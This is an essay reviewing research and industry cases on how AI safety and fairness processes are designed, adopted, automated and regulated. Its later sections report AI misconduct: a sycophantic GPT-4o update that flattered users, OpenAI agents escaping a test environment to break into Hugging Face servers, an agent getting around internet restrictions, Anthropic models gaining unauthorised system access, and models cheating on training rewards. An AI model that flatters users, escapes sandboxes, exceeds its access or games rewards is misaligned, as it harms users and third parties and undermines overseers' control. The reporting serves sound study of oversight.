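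Madaio and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies to develop a checklist for finding unfair treatment by AI systems. The practitioners included 15 product or programme managers and 18 engineers or data scientists.

The study began with 14 interviews about how people were handling fairness problems, so it relied on their descriptions of the work rather than observation. Fairness wasn't an official part of most teams' procedures, and it was neglected when time was short. One participant said "the first things to go are the ones that aren't official processes". People who raised a concern also risked being seen as troublemakers. One participant contrasted this with accessibility, where a checklist had made it clear what anyone could ask for, and teams now held back products with problems they would once have ignored. Practitioners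 who felt this way wanted more formality, which doesn't fit the idea that engineers simply prefer informal methods.

Two of the researchers and some colleagues wrote the first draft during the interviews, using earlier checklists and research. It covered six stages of a project, from the first idea to changes after launch, with six to fourteen items in each. The practitioners therefore revised an existing draft.

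In the first round of workshops, 19 people suggested changes to the draft checklist on sticky notes and used coloured dots to mark items that their teams would find especially easy or difficult. The researchers revised the checklist and drew storyboards of good and bad ways a company might introduce it. In the second round, 21 people commented on the new version and the storyboards, and sketched how they would like the checklist introduced. The researchers then made a final revision and suggested "pause points", times when a team is already stopping and could go through the items.

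Some participants worried that the checklist would contain numerical targets, which teams could meet without making anything fairer. The researchers included none. Teams have to define their own fairness criteria and discuss possible harms. This makes the checklist harder to game, but it is also harder to tell when an item is finished.

Most participants liked the idea of a fairness checklist, but the study ended before any team had tried this one on a product. Madaio and colleagues planned pilot studies for more feedback. The 2020 results cover what practitioners wanted and expected, but the study did not measure whether teams would use the checklist routinely or whether it would prevent harm.

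### Adapting the checklist to a project

Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, studied the checklist again with 13 practitioners from seven organisations. Only three had used it, and one had used a different ethics checklist, Deon. Most of the others described how they would adapt it, so the findings are based partly on experience and partly on speculation.

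To adapt the checklist, a team had to decide which items applied, add others for its own field, such as rules on medical privacy, and turn broad questions into tasks with deadlines and people assigned to them. One participant loved an item about who would gain or lose power through the system, but expected colleagues to ask, "What's something actionable?" A team building a model to schedule hospital appointments might turn that item into a comparison of waiting times for patients with and without internet access.

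The discussion could be useful in itself. The manager who had used Deon said that his team talked early on about whether a model should include race or gender. The team sometimes needed that information to measure whether the model treated groups differently. When the question came up again, the team could refer to the earlier conversation.

Adapting a process can also remove something important. Madaio and colleagues describe a team that used a template to document one dataset, then modified its version for a second dataset it thought was similar. The earlier version lacked sections that turned out to matter for the second. Another participant wanted to add the fairness questions to the existing privacy review because colleagues were tired of reviews. This would save time, but fairness might get little attention in a meeting about privacy.

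Participants mostly expected product managers to adapt the checklist, but many did not know who should decide whether an item was complete. One wanted a responsible AI adviser with the authority to question whether a project should go ahead. The Deon user preferred to think of a checklist as "a grassroots thing" and feared that if a compliance officer required it, people would "just do it as busywork".

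These interviews show what adaptation involves, but the researchers did not watch the teams at work or count the harms the teams found. They recruited participants from their own networks and from message boards on AI fairness, so the participants were probably more interested in the subject than most engineers.

### Staff who thought the checks did not apply to them

Even a well-adapted checklist can fail if people don't think about its questions. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, a study of a technology organisation that wanted everyone to adopt its responsible AI process. The researchers had planned to improve the organisation's templates, checklists and audits. During 2023 they observed 15 meetings and working sessions, and interviewed two governance team members and three data scientists.

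Although the governance team had written step-by-step instructions, trained people and coached them individually, many data scientists still did as little as possible. One skipped the sections of a design template on fairness and validation, and filled in only what helped her trace her data. Another team completed the assessment templates afterwards, to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked a data scientist about possible concerns, the data scientist immediately said the project had none.

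The researchers concluded that a better template would not solve this. They suspected that news reports about race and gender bias had given staff a narrow idea of what could go wrong. Someone working on a system that seemed unrelated to either might never consider privacy or physical safety. These observations come from one organisation, and the researchers relied on notes because they could not record the meetings.

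Their answer was the "sticky story", a short account of an unexpected harm that the reader's own AI system might cause. The name comes from *Made to Stick*, a book about memorable ideas. In one example, software schedules lift repairs based on how much people use each lift. It keeps postponing repairs to the accessible lift because only one employee uses it, and he is eventually trapped inside for hours.

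A language model writes such stories from a description of the product. It first lists the people the product might affect, including some whom developers would probably overlook. It combines these people with different types of harm to produce many stories, then rewrites the stories to be more surprising. The system groups similar stories and samples from the smallest groups, which are most likely to contain unusual ideas. It then makes the sampled stories more concrete and severe, and selects the two with the most serious consequences.

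Nahar and colleagues used GPT-4o to generate 120 sticky stories and compared them with 120 plain ones that it generated from a single request. GPT-4o also rated the stories. It rated 78% of the sticky stories as surprising, compared with 35% of the plain ones, but it rated fewer of the sticky stories as relevant (89% compared with 98%) because some were too dramatic. A researcher's ratings of 30 stories closely matched the model's on both qualities.

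### An experiment with 29 practitioners

The researchers then tested the stories on 29 practitioners they recruited online. Their advertisements mentioned evaluating machine learning in general, and they screened out applicants with a strong interest in responsible AI. Even so, five participants were keen advocates of it.

Each participant assessed one of their own projects using two sections of Microsoft's impact assessment form. Everyone completed the first section without stories. For the second, they were randomly assigned to see either two plain stories or two sticky ones. The reported averages are consistent with 13 people seeing plain stories and 16 seeing sticky ones.

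| Average per participant | Plain group, no stories | Plain group, plain stories | Sticky group, no stories | Sticky group, sticky stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent | 7.5 | 8.3 | 5.4 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed | 1.46 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| Categories of harm | 1.23 | 0.31 new | 0.81 | 1.38 new |

Participants with sticky stories spent twice as long on the second section as those with plain stories and added more than four times as many new categories of harm. The second comparison slightly overstates the benefit of sticky stories, because the sticky group had found fewer categories in the first section and so had more left to find. Over both sections, the sticky group covered about 2.2 categories per person, compared with 1.5 in the plain group. The difference in new categories remained statistically significant after the researchers allowed for results in the first section.

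Extra time is a weaker sign of careful thought, because participants could ask for more stories. One read five and spent 31 minutes on the task. But participants also changed their minds in the recordings. One who worked on code generation first dismissed responsible AI as irrelevant to the field and listed no harms. After reading the stories, the participant still found them implausible but acknowledged that a model could work worse on code written by people who don't use English.

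Nahar and colleagues judged the quality of participants' work only by how many kinds of harm they listed. They did not assess whether those harms were likely or whether the participants' products became safer. Two months later, nine of the 25 participants they surveyed replied. The six who had seen sticky stories described changes such as stricter data labelling, while the three who had seen plain ones reported little or no action. Nine self-reports are too few to establish a lasting effect, and the experiment was a single session with a researcher present.

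Some participants worked at companies that enforced responsible AI reviews. Those who saw plain stories mostly continued to treat the exercise as a formality, while those who saw sticky ones thought more about the risks and their own part in them. Neither group had written the form or the stories, so ownership can't explain the difference. A compliance team could add sticky stories to a form that is already compulsory.

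The stories could also mislead people, because the system is designed to favour unusual and severe harms. An engineer might prepare for a dramatic accident and neglect a common fault that inconveniences thousands of users. Staff who see such stories before every launch may also stop reacting to them, as they seem to have done with the news.

### Prompts during prototyping and a shared template

Even a persuasive warning may come too late if the team has already built the product. *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) puts warnings in the tool where people write and test instructions for a language model. If someone is building an English-to-French translator, for example, an alert symbol indicates possible risks. Clicking it opens a sidebar with relevant news articles and a language model's suggestions of possible uses and harms. The developer can open another screen to see who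 might be affected and how, and edit the suggestions.

Like the software warnings that Facebook moved into code review, these warnings reach developers while the design is still easy to change. Better timing may not be enough for people who think the subject is irrelevant. Nahar and colleagues suspect that such tools work best for developers who are already motivated, since earlier evaluations did not account for participants' motivation. Researchers would still need to find out how often developers open the warnings in ordinary work and whether the finished applications cause less harm.

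None of the 48 people who worked on the fairness checklist had a legal or compliance role. Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) designed the impact assessment template mentioned earlier with both compliance specialists and AI developers, as they describe in *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners and AI Compliance Experts*. Nahar and colleagues report that Bogucka's team also evaluated the template with both groups.

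Engineers and compliance specialists each know something the other needs. Suppose a law requires a company to describe foreseeable misuse. A compliance specialist knows how much detail a regulator would expect, while an engineer knows that the company already keeps a log of requests the model has refused. Together they could write a question that the engineer can answer from the log in ten minutes. But they could also each insist on their own questions and produce a longer form, or agree to leave out a test that both find awkward.

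An evaluation with both groups can show whether they find a template clear and whether it contains the information they need. Researchers would have to study actual launches to learn whether teams complete the template properly under deadline and whether doing so prevents any harm.

### People outside the company

The people who use a safety process are often not the people it protects. In the checklist workshops, many participants agreed that teams should consult the people their systems might affect, but most thought this would be difficult because they lacked the resources or suitable methods. They also expected trouble monitoring fairness after launch. The researchers kept the monitoring items and included consultation in every stage. If they had removed everything that participants found difficult, both safeguards could have been lost.

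Consultation can leave out some of the people a product affects. In an example from Madaio and colleagues, a researcher working on software that predicts crime might ask the police officers who will use it for their views, but not the residents of the neighbourhoods where it sends the officers. Some participants in their study had consulted affected communities but still did not know how much weight to give those communities' views, since paying customers usually had more influence over the product.

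Choosing one representative from each group would not solve the problem either. Madaio, Stark and colleagues warn in *AI Fairness Checklist* that considering groups separately can hide harms to people who belong to several of them. A speech recognition system might work well for most women and most older people but badly for older women with a particular accent.

Sticky stories and Farsight both use a language model to describe hypothetical people whom developers might overlook. This is quick and can draw attention to a neglected problem, but hypothetical people can't correct a mistaken assumption. A real person who depends on an accessible lift, for example, could tell engineers how long a repair can wait and whether the building has another way out.

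Engineers are well placed to decide when a check fits into their work and how to carry it out, but they have less claim to decide alone that a check is unnecessary when other people would bear the harm. Before removing a check, a company could require agreement from someone outside the product team who has consulted the people the check protects.

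## Reviews required by regulators and by central teams at technology companies

Most companies in the studies so far were adding or redesigning safety checks. Meta instead took a review required by a legal settlement and moved much of the decision from central reviewers to the teams building the products.

### Meta's privacy review

Facebook (now Meta) had been under a privacy order from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) since 2012. The FTC (2019) imposed a $5 billion penalty and a much stricter order, which a court approved in April 2020. The FTC had accused Facebook of misleading users about how much control they had over their data and what other businesses could see, and of failing to run an adequate privacy programme.

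Under the new order, Facebook had to carry out and document a privacy review of every new or modified product, service or practice. It had to share the written reviews with an independent assessor and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Only a committee of independent board members could remove the compliance officers who ran the programme. Zuckerberg and the officers had to certify every quarter that the company was complying, and a false certificate could bring criminal penalties. These rules partly answer the objection that a compliance department has no reason to demand more checking than its executives want.

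Meta's reviewers asked whether a change might violate users' privacy, harm children or spread misleading or toxic content. Product teams needed their approval before releasing an update to billions of users. Protti (2026) writes in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that Meta conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year, and that experts often spent hours gathering information and filling in forms before a review could start.

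There is little public evidence of how much harm the reviews prevented. The FTC later alleged that Facebook had misdescribed one privacy feature both before and after the new order. It also alleged that coding errors in Messenger Kids, an app for children under 13, let children join group chats with people their parents had not approved. Those errors date from 2017 to 2019, so they aren't evidence that the later review failed. But a reviewer who read only the plan for the app could have missed them, because the plan itself was sound.

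### Giving product teams the decision

*Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), a report for the American broadcaster NPR, describes internal documents on Meta's plan to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an "instant decision" from an AI system, listing the risks and what the team had to do about them. The team itself would confirm that it had met those requirements before launch. People would still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but not by default, and product teams would decide when to request a human review.

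Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for product, told staff that the aim was to simplify decisions and that the company was "empowering product teams". Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that it audited them, and that people still handled new and complex issues. Yet the documents showed Meta considering automating reviews that covered AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Both accounts could be accurate if most changes in those areas are minor. The process would then rely heavily on the questionnaire to separate minor changes from serious ones, and the people answering it may not recognise a risk. The data scientists who told Nahar and colleagues that their projects raised no concerns would presumably have answered a questionnaire the same way.

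The main objections from current and former staff concerned incentives and expertise. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most engineers and product managers are not privacy experts and that the company does not primarily judge them on privacy. It does judge product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Krieger also said that some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. A former executive expected that launching more products with less opposition would create more harm. Krieger had left before the change and the executive spoke anonymously, so these are informed predictions, but they match what Holmstrom and Milgrom's model implies about unrewarded checks.

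The change also has reasonable arguments in its favor. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, told NPR that automated systems could cut duplicated work, although people would need to check them. An automated system could also fill in forms and give comments while engineers are still writing code. Getting feedback at that stage is what led Facebook's developers to start fixing the faults Infer reported.

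Whether audits can make up for the missing reviewers depends on how many decisions the auditors examine. In an invented example, a company reviews 20,000 changes a year and automates 90% of the reviews, or 18,000. If the software misses a serious risk in one of every 200, it lets through 90 risky changes. Auditors who re-examine a random 2% of the automated decisions would check 360 and find about two of the 90, even if they recognise every mistake they see. They would learn that the software makes mistakes, but about 88 risky changes would still reach users. The auditors would do better to concentrate on areas such as products for children or teams whose answers had been wrong before.

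Meta's change doesn't make the review engineer-led in the sense used here. The change came from the chief privacy officer, and although product engineers gained the power to decide, there is no sign that they designed the questionnaire. The case is therefore better evidence about who should judge the results of a check than about who should design it.

### What happened next

Meta disputed NPR's account. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, complained of "unfortunate mischaracterizations", and the company said the plan had nothing to do with replacing human reviews, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Software did later replace some reviewers, however. In October 2025, Meta let go of more than 100 people in its risk organisation, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025), which cites a New York Times report.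 Molla's *Meta says it’s replacing jobs with tech in new round of layoffs* quotes a memo in which Protti told staff that automation had made compliance more accurate and reliable, so Meta needed fewer roles in some areas.

By March 2026 Meta had expanded its privacy review into a company-wide "Risk Review". Protti says AI does a first pass in most cases, while experts check its accuracy and focus on the hardest problems. He wants manual work to be "the fallback — not the default". He calls the results clear, but gives no error rates and does not say whether experts check every decision or only a sample.

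Other people have since gained some oversight of Meta's products. In August 2026 a court approved a settlement between Meta and 29 states over alleged harms to children, in which Meta admitted no wrongdoing. Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States* explains that an auditor chosen jointly by Meta and a committee of the states will examine new protections such as age checks and time limits for teenagers. The auditor's job does not include assessing the automated risk review.

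Neither Meta nor its critics have published counts of privacy or safety failures before and after the change. Even with such counts, the cause of any difference would be hard to identify, because Meta ended its fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hate speech shortly before it told staff about the new process. The EU might offer a better comparison, because NPR's documents indicated that Meta's Irish headquarters would keep control of product and data decisions there. A researcher with access to Meta's records could compare faults in features launched both in the EU and elsewhere, although stricter European law would also explain some of the difference.

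### Laws that let companies write their own rules

As the FTC summarises its order, Meta must review each product and document the result, but the summary doesn't specify whether a person or a program has to do the reviewing. Much recent AI law gives companies similar freedom. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, explain the approach by comparing three points at which a government can intervene:

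- *Technology-based* regulation prescribes what a firm must do. An AI law of this kind might list the exact tests to run before a launch.
- *Performance-based* regulation sets the result, such as a maximum share of dangerous answers, and leaves the method to the firm.
- *Management-based* regulation requires the firm to study its own risks, write a plan for controlling them and, usually, follow the plan.

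Coglianese and Lazer argue that management-based regulation, which requires firms to plan their own safety measures, suits problems where firms differ too much for one set of instructions and regulators can't easily measure the harm. Both conditions hold for advanced AI. Developers build different models and change them often, and regulators can't wait for a catastrophe to find out whether a safeguard works.

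Four sets of rules now affect safety work inside the leading AI developers, and all of them are mainly management-based.

| Law | What the law fixes | What the company decides | Outside check | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties to test the most capable models and reduce serious risks; the voluntary Code adds steps and timing | Most tests, risk limits and safeguards | EU AI Office | Duties began in August 2025 |
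| California SB 53 | Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it | What the framework promises | State fines, but no compulsory audit | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Nearly the same as California | The same | No compulsory audit | In force from January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Nearly the same, with a yearly review of the framework | The same | Yearly independent audit | In force from January 2027; framework and audit duties from 2028 |

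The EU's rules prescribe the most procedure, especially for companies that sign the Code. The three American laws share a template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They specify when a company must report and what subjects its framework must cover, but not what result should stop a launch. According to DLA Piper (2026), all three require developers to implement, publish and comply with a framework for catastrophic risks, publish transparency reports, and send state officials risk assessments and reports of critical safety incidents.

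Several developers had written frameworks before any law required one. Once a law does, a test that an engineer ran by company policy becomes a legal duty if the framework promises it. This gives engineers who want the test a stronger argument for time to do it, as practitioners found with earlier laws. It also gives the company's lawyers a reason to promise less, because a promise of "appropriate testing" is much harder to violate than a promise to test 500 prompts against a named threshold.

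The Illinois law also requires a developer to publish any material change to its framework within 30 days and justify it, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Outsiders would find out if a company dropped an important test to save time, but engineers who want to replace a poor test with a better one may face a longer discussion with the legal department.

### What an Illinois audit would examine

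SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the only one of the three state laws to require independent audits. Cooley (2026) sees this as a move from self-reported compliance to outside verification. The audits apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Latham & Watkins (2026) report that only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These sums are small for the largest developers, so the publicity around a bad audit may matter more than the fine.

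According to Skadden, the auditor examines whether the developer has met its legal obligations and whether its internal compliance controls work. This could expose decoupling between a developer's framework and its practice. If the framework promises an independent review before each launch, an auditor can check the dates and question the reviewer to find out whether the review took place. But a developer with an undemanding framework could pass by following it.

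The developer also hires the auditor. Coglianese and Lazer warn that private auditors have an incentive to please their clients by being somewhat lax, so a regulator has to ask both whether the firm committed a violation and whether the auditor should have caught it.

### Evidence from food, chemicals and pollution

Coglianese and Lazer expected firms to comply more readily with rules they had written themselves, because managers would think the rules reasonable and would know more than the government about their firms' risks. This is the argument for engineer-led processes, applied to whole companies, and it doesn't apply directly to the people who do the work. A plan written by a firm's compliance department is the firm's own rule, but to an engineer who never saw a draft, it is as much imposed as a government regulation.

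Under American food safety rules from the late 1990s, for example, each firm had to trace its production process and identify the points where it could control contamination, such as cooking or chilling meat. It set a limit for each point, planned what to do if a batch went outside the limit, and kept records for inspectors.

Many firms wrote poor plans. Three years after the rules took effect, most fish processors still had plans that did not comply. In 2000 and 2001, the US Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth and found significant violations at 44, including 42 where the firm had not fully analysed its hazards. The 47 plants were less than 1% of those the department inspects and may not have been typical. The figures also don't measure whether workers followed the sound parts of the plans.

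The inspectors struggled too. The agency responsible for fish inspected only one product line at each processor, once a year. In about half of cases that line wasn't running that day, so the inspector could only read the paperwork. The Department of Agriculture had staff in every meat plant, but they could judge only whether the firm followed its plan, not whether the plan was good. An AI auditor who checks a company against its own framework could have much the same problem.

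Health nevertheless seemed to improve. Salmonella contamination fell by about 10% to 60%, depending on the type of meat, and illness from seven major food-borne bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Even incomplete plans may have led firms to deal with some hazards they had ignored. But like the early results from surgical checklists, these are before-and-after figures without a comparison group, and Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge that other changes could have contributed.

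The evidence from other industries has similar weaknesses. Damage claims in the chemical industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997, but the US workplace safety agency didn't adopt its management-based rule until 1992, halfway through. Massachusetts required firms to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals, and use fell by 41% between 1990 and 1999, but many neighbouring states without such a law also did better than the national average on toxic emissions. Three years after the 2003 article, Coglianese and Nash (2006) still found relatively few empirical studies of management-based strategies and little effort to combine their results. California's randomised workplace inspections are better evidence that enforcement reduces harm, although they tested enforcement of ordinary safety rules, not of plans that firms had written.

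Coglianese and Lazer also identify a problem that more inspections may not solve. The main reason to let a firm write its own plan is that it has special knowledge of its process. But the firm can also use that knowledge to identify hazards an inspector would never notice and leave them out of the plan, especially if they are expensive to fix. An AI developer might similarly know of a weakness in its model that no outside evaluator has thought to test for. The whistleblower protections in the Illinois law could help, because an engineer who knows about the omission could report it.

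### Promises without enforcement

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, which included testing models for dangerous capabilities, protecting them from theft and reporting on their safety. Apple joined in 2024. The commitments came with no penalties and no system for monitoring the companies. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched what each company had published by the end of 2024 for evidence.

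The average score was 53.3% and the median 50%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, and Apple lowest with 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten. One of the weakest areas was the security of model weights, the files that contain a trained model and would let a thief run it. Eleven companies scored zero, and the average was 17% according to the paper's abstract. (Its results section gives 22.9%, which is higher than the individual scores it reports would allow.)

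Some high scores mean little. For example, companies averaged 92.2% on labelling AI-generated sound and images, partly because those that made no such models received the points automatically. The most relevant question here was whether a company had empowered its trust and safety team. Wang and colleagues looked for evidence that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks, and only Google and Inflection, a smaller AI developer, received the point.

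The scores measure public evidence that companies kept their voluntary promises, so they don't establish that companies keep about half of them. Wang and colleagues gave a zero when they found too little public evidence, and most of the commitments did not oblige companies to publish any. A company may have guarded its model weights well and said nothing, since describing the defences could help a thief. Other companies may have earned points for work they would have done anyway. The commitments were also worded so vaguely that two scorers working separately disagreed on about a quarter of the answers before discussing them. Because no similar group of companies faced the same commitments with penalties attached, the study can't show how much enforcement would have raised the scores.

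The new state laws address part of this problem by requiring frameworks and transparency reports, so a company can break the law by failing to publish them. From 2028, auditors in Illinois should also be able to examine security measures that a company has good reason to keep out of its public reports.

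## How safety processes were made and changed at frontier AI labs

Companies' own announcements contain more information about how a safety process began and what happened to it later than the White House scores do, although companies seldom name the person who first proposed it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published fairly detailed accounts, covering events from the first frontier safety frameworks in 2023 to a delayed training run in November 2026.

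### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy assigned models to AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. A more capable model would need stronger protection against theft and misuse. Anthropic pledged to pause training or delay a release if it could not have those protections ready in time.

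Anthropic credited the approach to ARC Evals, an outside research group now called METR that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic's board approved the policy and had to approve any changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who choose some of the directors. An engineer or product manager therefore couldn't waive the pledge to meet a launch date, but the board could, and no outsider had the power to stop it. The public record does not show how much the engineers who ran the tests helped write the policy.

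Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in October 2024, extended the maximum interval between checks for gains from fine-tuning (further training after the main run) from three months to six. Anthropic also admitted that it had finished one set of tests a few days late during the policy's first year. The lapse was minor, but the admission is evidence of how the policy was used in practice, which the published text alone can't provide.

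In May 2025 Anthropic applied the third safety level in its policy for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. The policy led engineers to add filters against help with biological weapons and to tighten security. About a week before Anthropic had to meet the level's security standard, it narrowed the standard to no longer require protection against certain insiders stealing a model.

The pledge lasted 29 months, until Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In a statement to Time magazine, quoted in TBPN Digest's *anthropic dials back core safety commitments citing competitive pressure* (2026), a spokeswoman said that policymakers had shifted their focus towards competitiveness and economic growth, while discussions of safety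 had made little progress in Washington. She said the change was unrelated to the company's dispute with the Pentagon over military and surveillance uses of its models. The public record does not show which staff proposed the change.

The new version relies on regular risk reports and published goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets goals for security, safeguards, alignment (making models behave as intended) and policy. Anthropic says it published the goals partly because it expects many of them to need work from several departments. A security engineer who needs another team's help can point to a published goal. But missing a goal does not stop a training run, whereas the old pledge was supposed to stop one.

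A reasonable argument for the change is that if one company stops and its rivals build the same dangerous model a few months later, the pause may have protected nobody. But the pledge no longer applies when competitors are close behind, which is when keeping it would have put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage.

### Publishing early and revising

More than a year earlier, Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, had defended frameworks that their authors expected to change. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025, so he is not a neutral judge of its policy.

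He begins by arguing that the risks of AI are broader and vaguer than those of older industries. Nuclear regulators estimate the probability of a limited set of accidents that could damage a reactor's core, and drug regulators look for effects on health measures chosen in advance. To judge whether a future AI model could help someone make a biological weapon, a company would need to know which steps the model could help with, who might use it, and whether its safeguards would hold. There may be no good evidence on any of this until such a model exists, and by then the danger may exist too.

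Karnofsky thinks risk management could take decades to mature in the usual way, so he recommends treating a safety policy like the first version of a software product. A company publishes a rough commitment, tries to follow it, finds out what doesn't work and revises it. Google DeepMind did roughly this in 2024, when it called its framework exploratory and said it expected the framework to evolve. Karnofsky suggests that critics worry less about the lack of rigour in early versions and ask how often companies revise them, and whether companies list and eventually settle the open questions.

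This way of working suits software engineers, and Google's code-checking system improved in much the same way. But Google's developers saw each bad warning within minutes. Catastrophes are rare, so a company that revises a framework for preventing them learns mostly how inconvenient the framework is to follow.

Revisions can also weaken a policy, and neither of Karnofsky's questions would help a reader tell those revisions from improvements. It would help to ask what the company had learned. A longer interval between tests, for example, might be sensible if the company had found that little changed in three months. The reasons Anthropic's spokeswoman gave for version 3.0 concerned politics. They may bear on whether one company pausing alone would do any good, but they are not evidence that the models had become safer or the safeguards better.

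### Testers who felt that something was off

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It agreed with almost everything users said, flattered them, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained its decision to release the update. Automated test results had looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the experts who talked with each model before launch had reported that this one's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about tone and style. None had explicitly identified sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. The company had to decide whether to hold back the update because of a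 few people's impressions when the measurements were favourable. It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

Part of the fault lay in the measurements. OpenAI had begun to train the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to give good ratings to answers that agree with them. The trial then measured whether much the same users liked the result. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that people who had the update were also more likely to come back to ChatGPT each day. That return rate mattered to the business, and the testers had no measurement of their own to set against it.

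The testers' objection was vague, and a company that cancelled a launch whenever someone felt uneasy would release very little. But OpenAI could have delayed the update for a week to find out what the testers had noticed.

OpenAI then changed its launch review. It said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was a matter of judgement and user trials looked good. It also promised tests for sycophancy and an optional early trial for users willing to give feedback. OpenAI's leaders could impose these rules on every launch, but the public record does not show who proposed them.

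OpenAI kept its sycophancy tests at least until its next major model, GPT-5, whose system card that August included their results. The promise to act on testers' judgement is harder to check. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI shelved the launch of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it failed internal safety tests. It is easier to stop a launch over a failed test than when the tests look good but experienced people are uneasy, which was the situation in April 2025.

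### The break-in at Hugging Face and OpenAI's response

In July 2026, OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, escaped from a test environment. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* recounts that they broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information for their task. METR investigated at OpenAI's invitation and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Hugging Face had announced the attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible.

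According to OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra* (2026), the company responded by pausing some training of its latest models for two weeks in August and keeping its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in another training run got around a restriction on internet access. OpenAI stopped that run. It said it would also pause most other work in which its most capable models used tools, and would restart when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

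One advantage of a pause over a new checklist is that an engineer in a hurry can't skip it. OpenAI's leaders had the authority to impose a pause, but they also decided when it would end. The public record does not show whether researchers, security staff or executives proposed either pause. The September incident came about three weeks after the first pause ended. The safeguards added in August may have been incomplete, but better monitoring may also have caught something that would have gone unnoticed in June.

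OpenAI also put forward a proposal on safety cases in September. A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms in Britain already have to write them. The main difference from a list of tests is that a safety case has to address doubts that no test covers, whereas a model that passes every test on a list can normally go ahead. If GPT-4o had needed a safety case, someone would have had to explain why the testers' unease was not a reason to wait.

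The people who know a model well enough to write its safety case are usually those who built it and want to release it. A proposal of this kind would therefore protect users only if independent reviewers could reject the safety case.

### Anthropic stops other work

The incident at OpenAI prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three cases, after an outside evaluator's test environment was mistakenly left connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes what the company changed. It also describes two projects that began in April, which show more about how a safety process is made.

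About 150 Anthropic product engineers moved to work on security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic dates the move to the spring, although ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presented it as a new step. Anthropic's security team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because a new model, Claude Mythos, would attract well-funded thieves. The team directed a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research. Some researchers also joined, and product teams stopped developing most new features.

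This is one of the few cases where the public record shows who proposed the change. The security team knew the problem well but was asking for other people's time, so for most of the 150 engineers the process came from outside. Launches had largely stopped, so the engineers did not have to fit the process around them. Microsoft gave its Windows engineers time in the same way in 2002, but most add-on programmes never gave engineers that time.

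The reassignment was temporary. Each team had to meet exit criteria before returning to its normal work, and most had done so by early summer. Exit criteria are better than a fixed end date, which a team can reach without finishing the work. Anthropic did not publish the criteria, so outsiders can't judge how strict they were. Some of the results should outlast the project, such as fewer accounts with permanent access to sensitive systems and computing clusters that block outgoing traffic unless someone allows it.

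The push still did not prevent the incidents Anthropic reported in July. It had focused on the company's own systems and overlooked tests, especially those run by outside organisations. Anthropic acknowledged that it had mostly relied on a single layer of defence for those tests.

### A month without new training environments

The second project was about reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises and earns rewards. If a task is badly made, the model can earn the reward by cheating. In February 2026 Anthropic threw away three days of training on one model after noticing signs of such cheating. By spring its engineers were producing environments faster than colleagues could check them. Automated monitors flagged suspect ones, but a person had to decide each case, and the faults accumulated.

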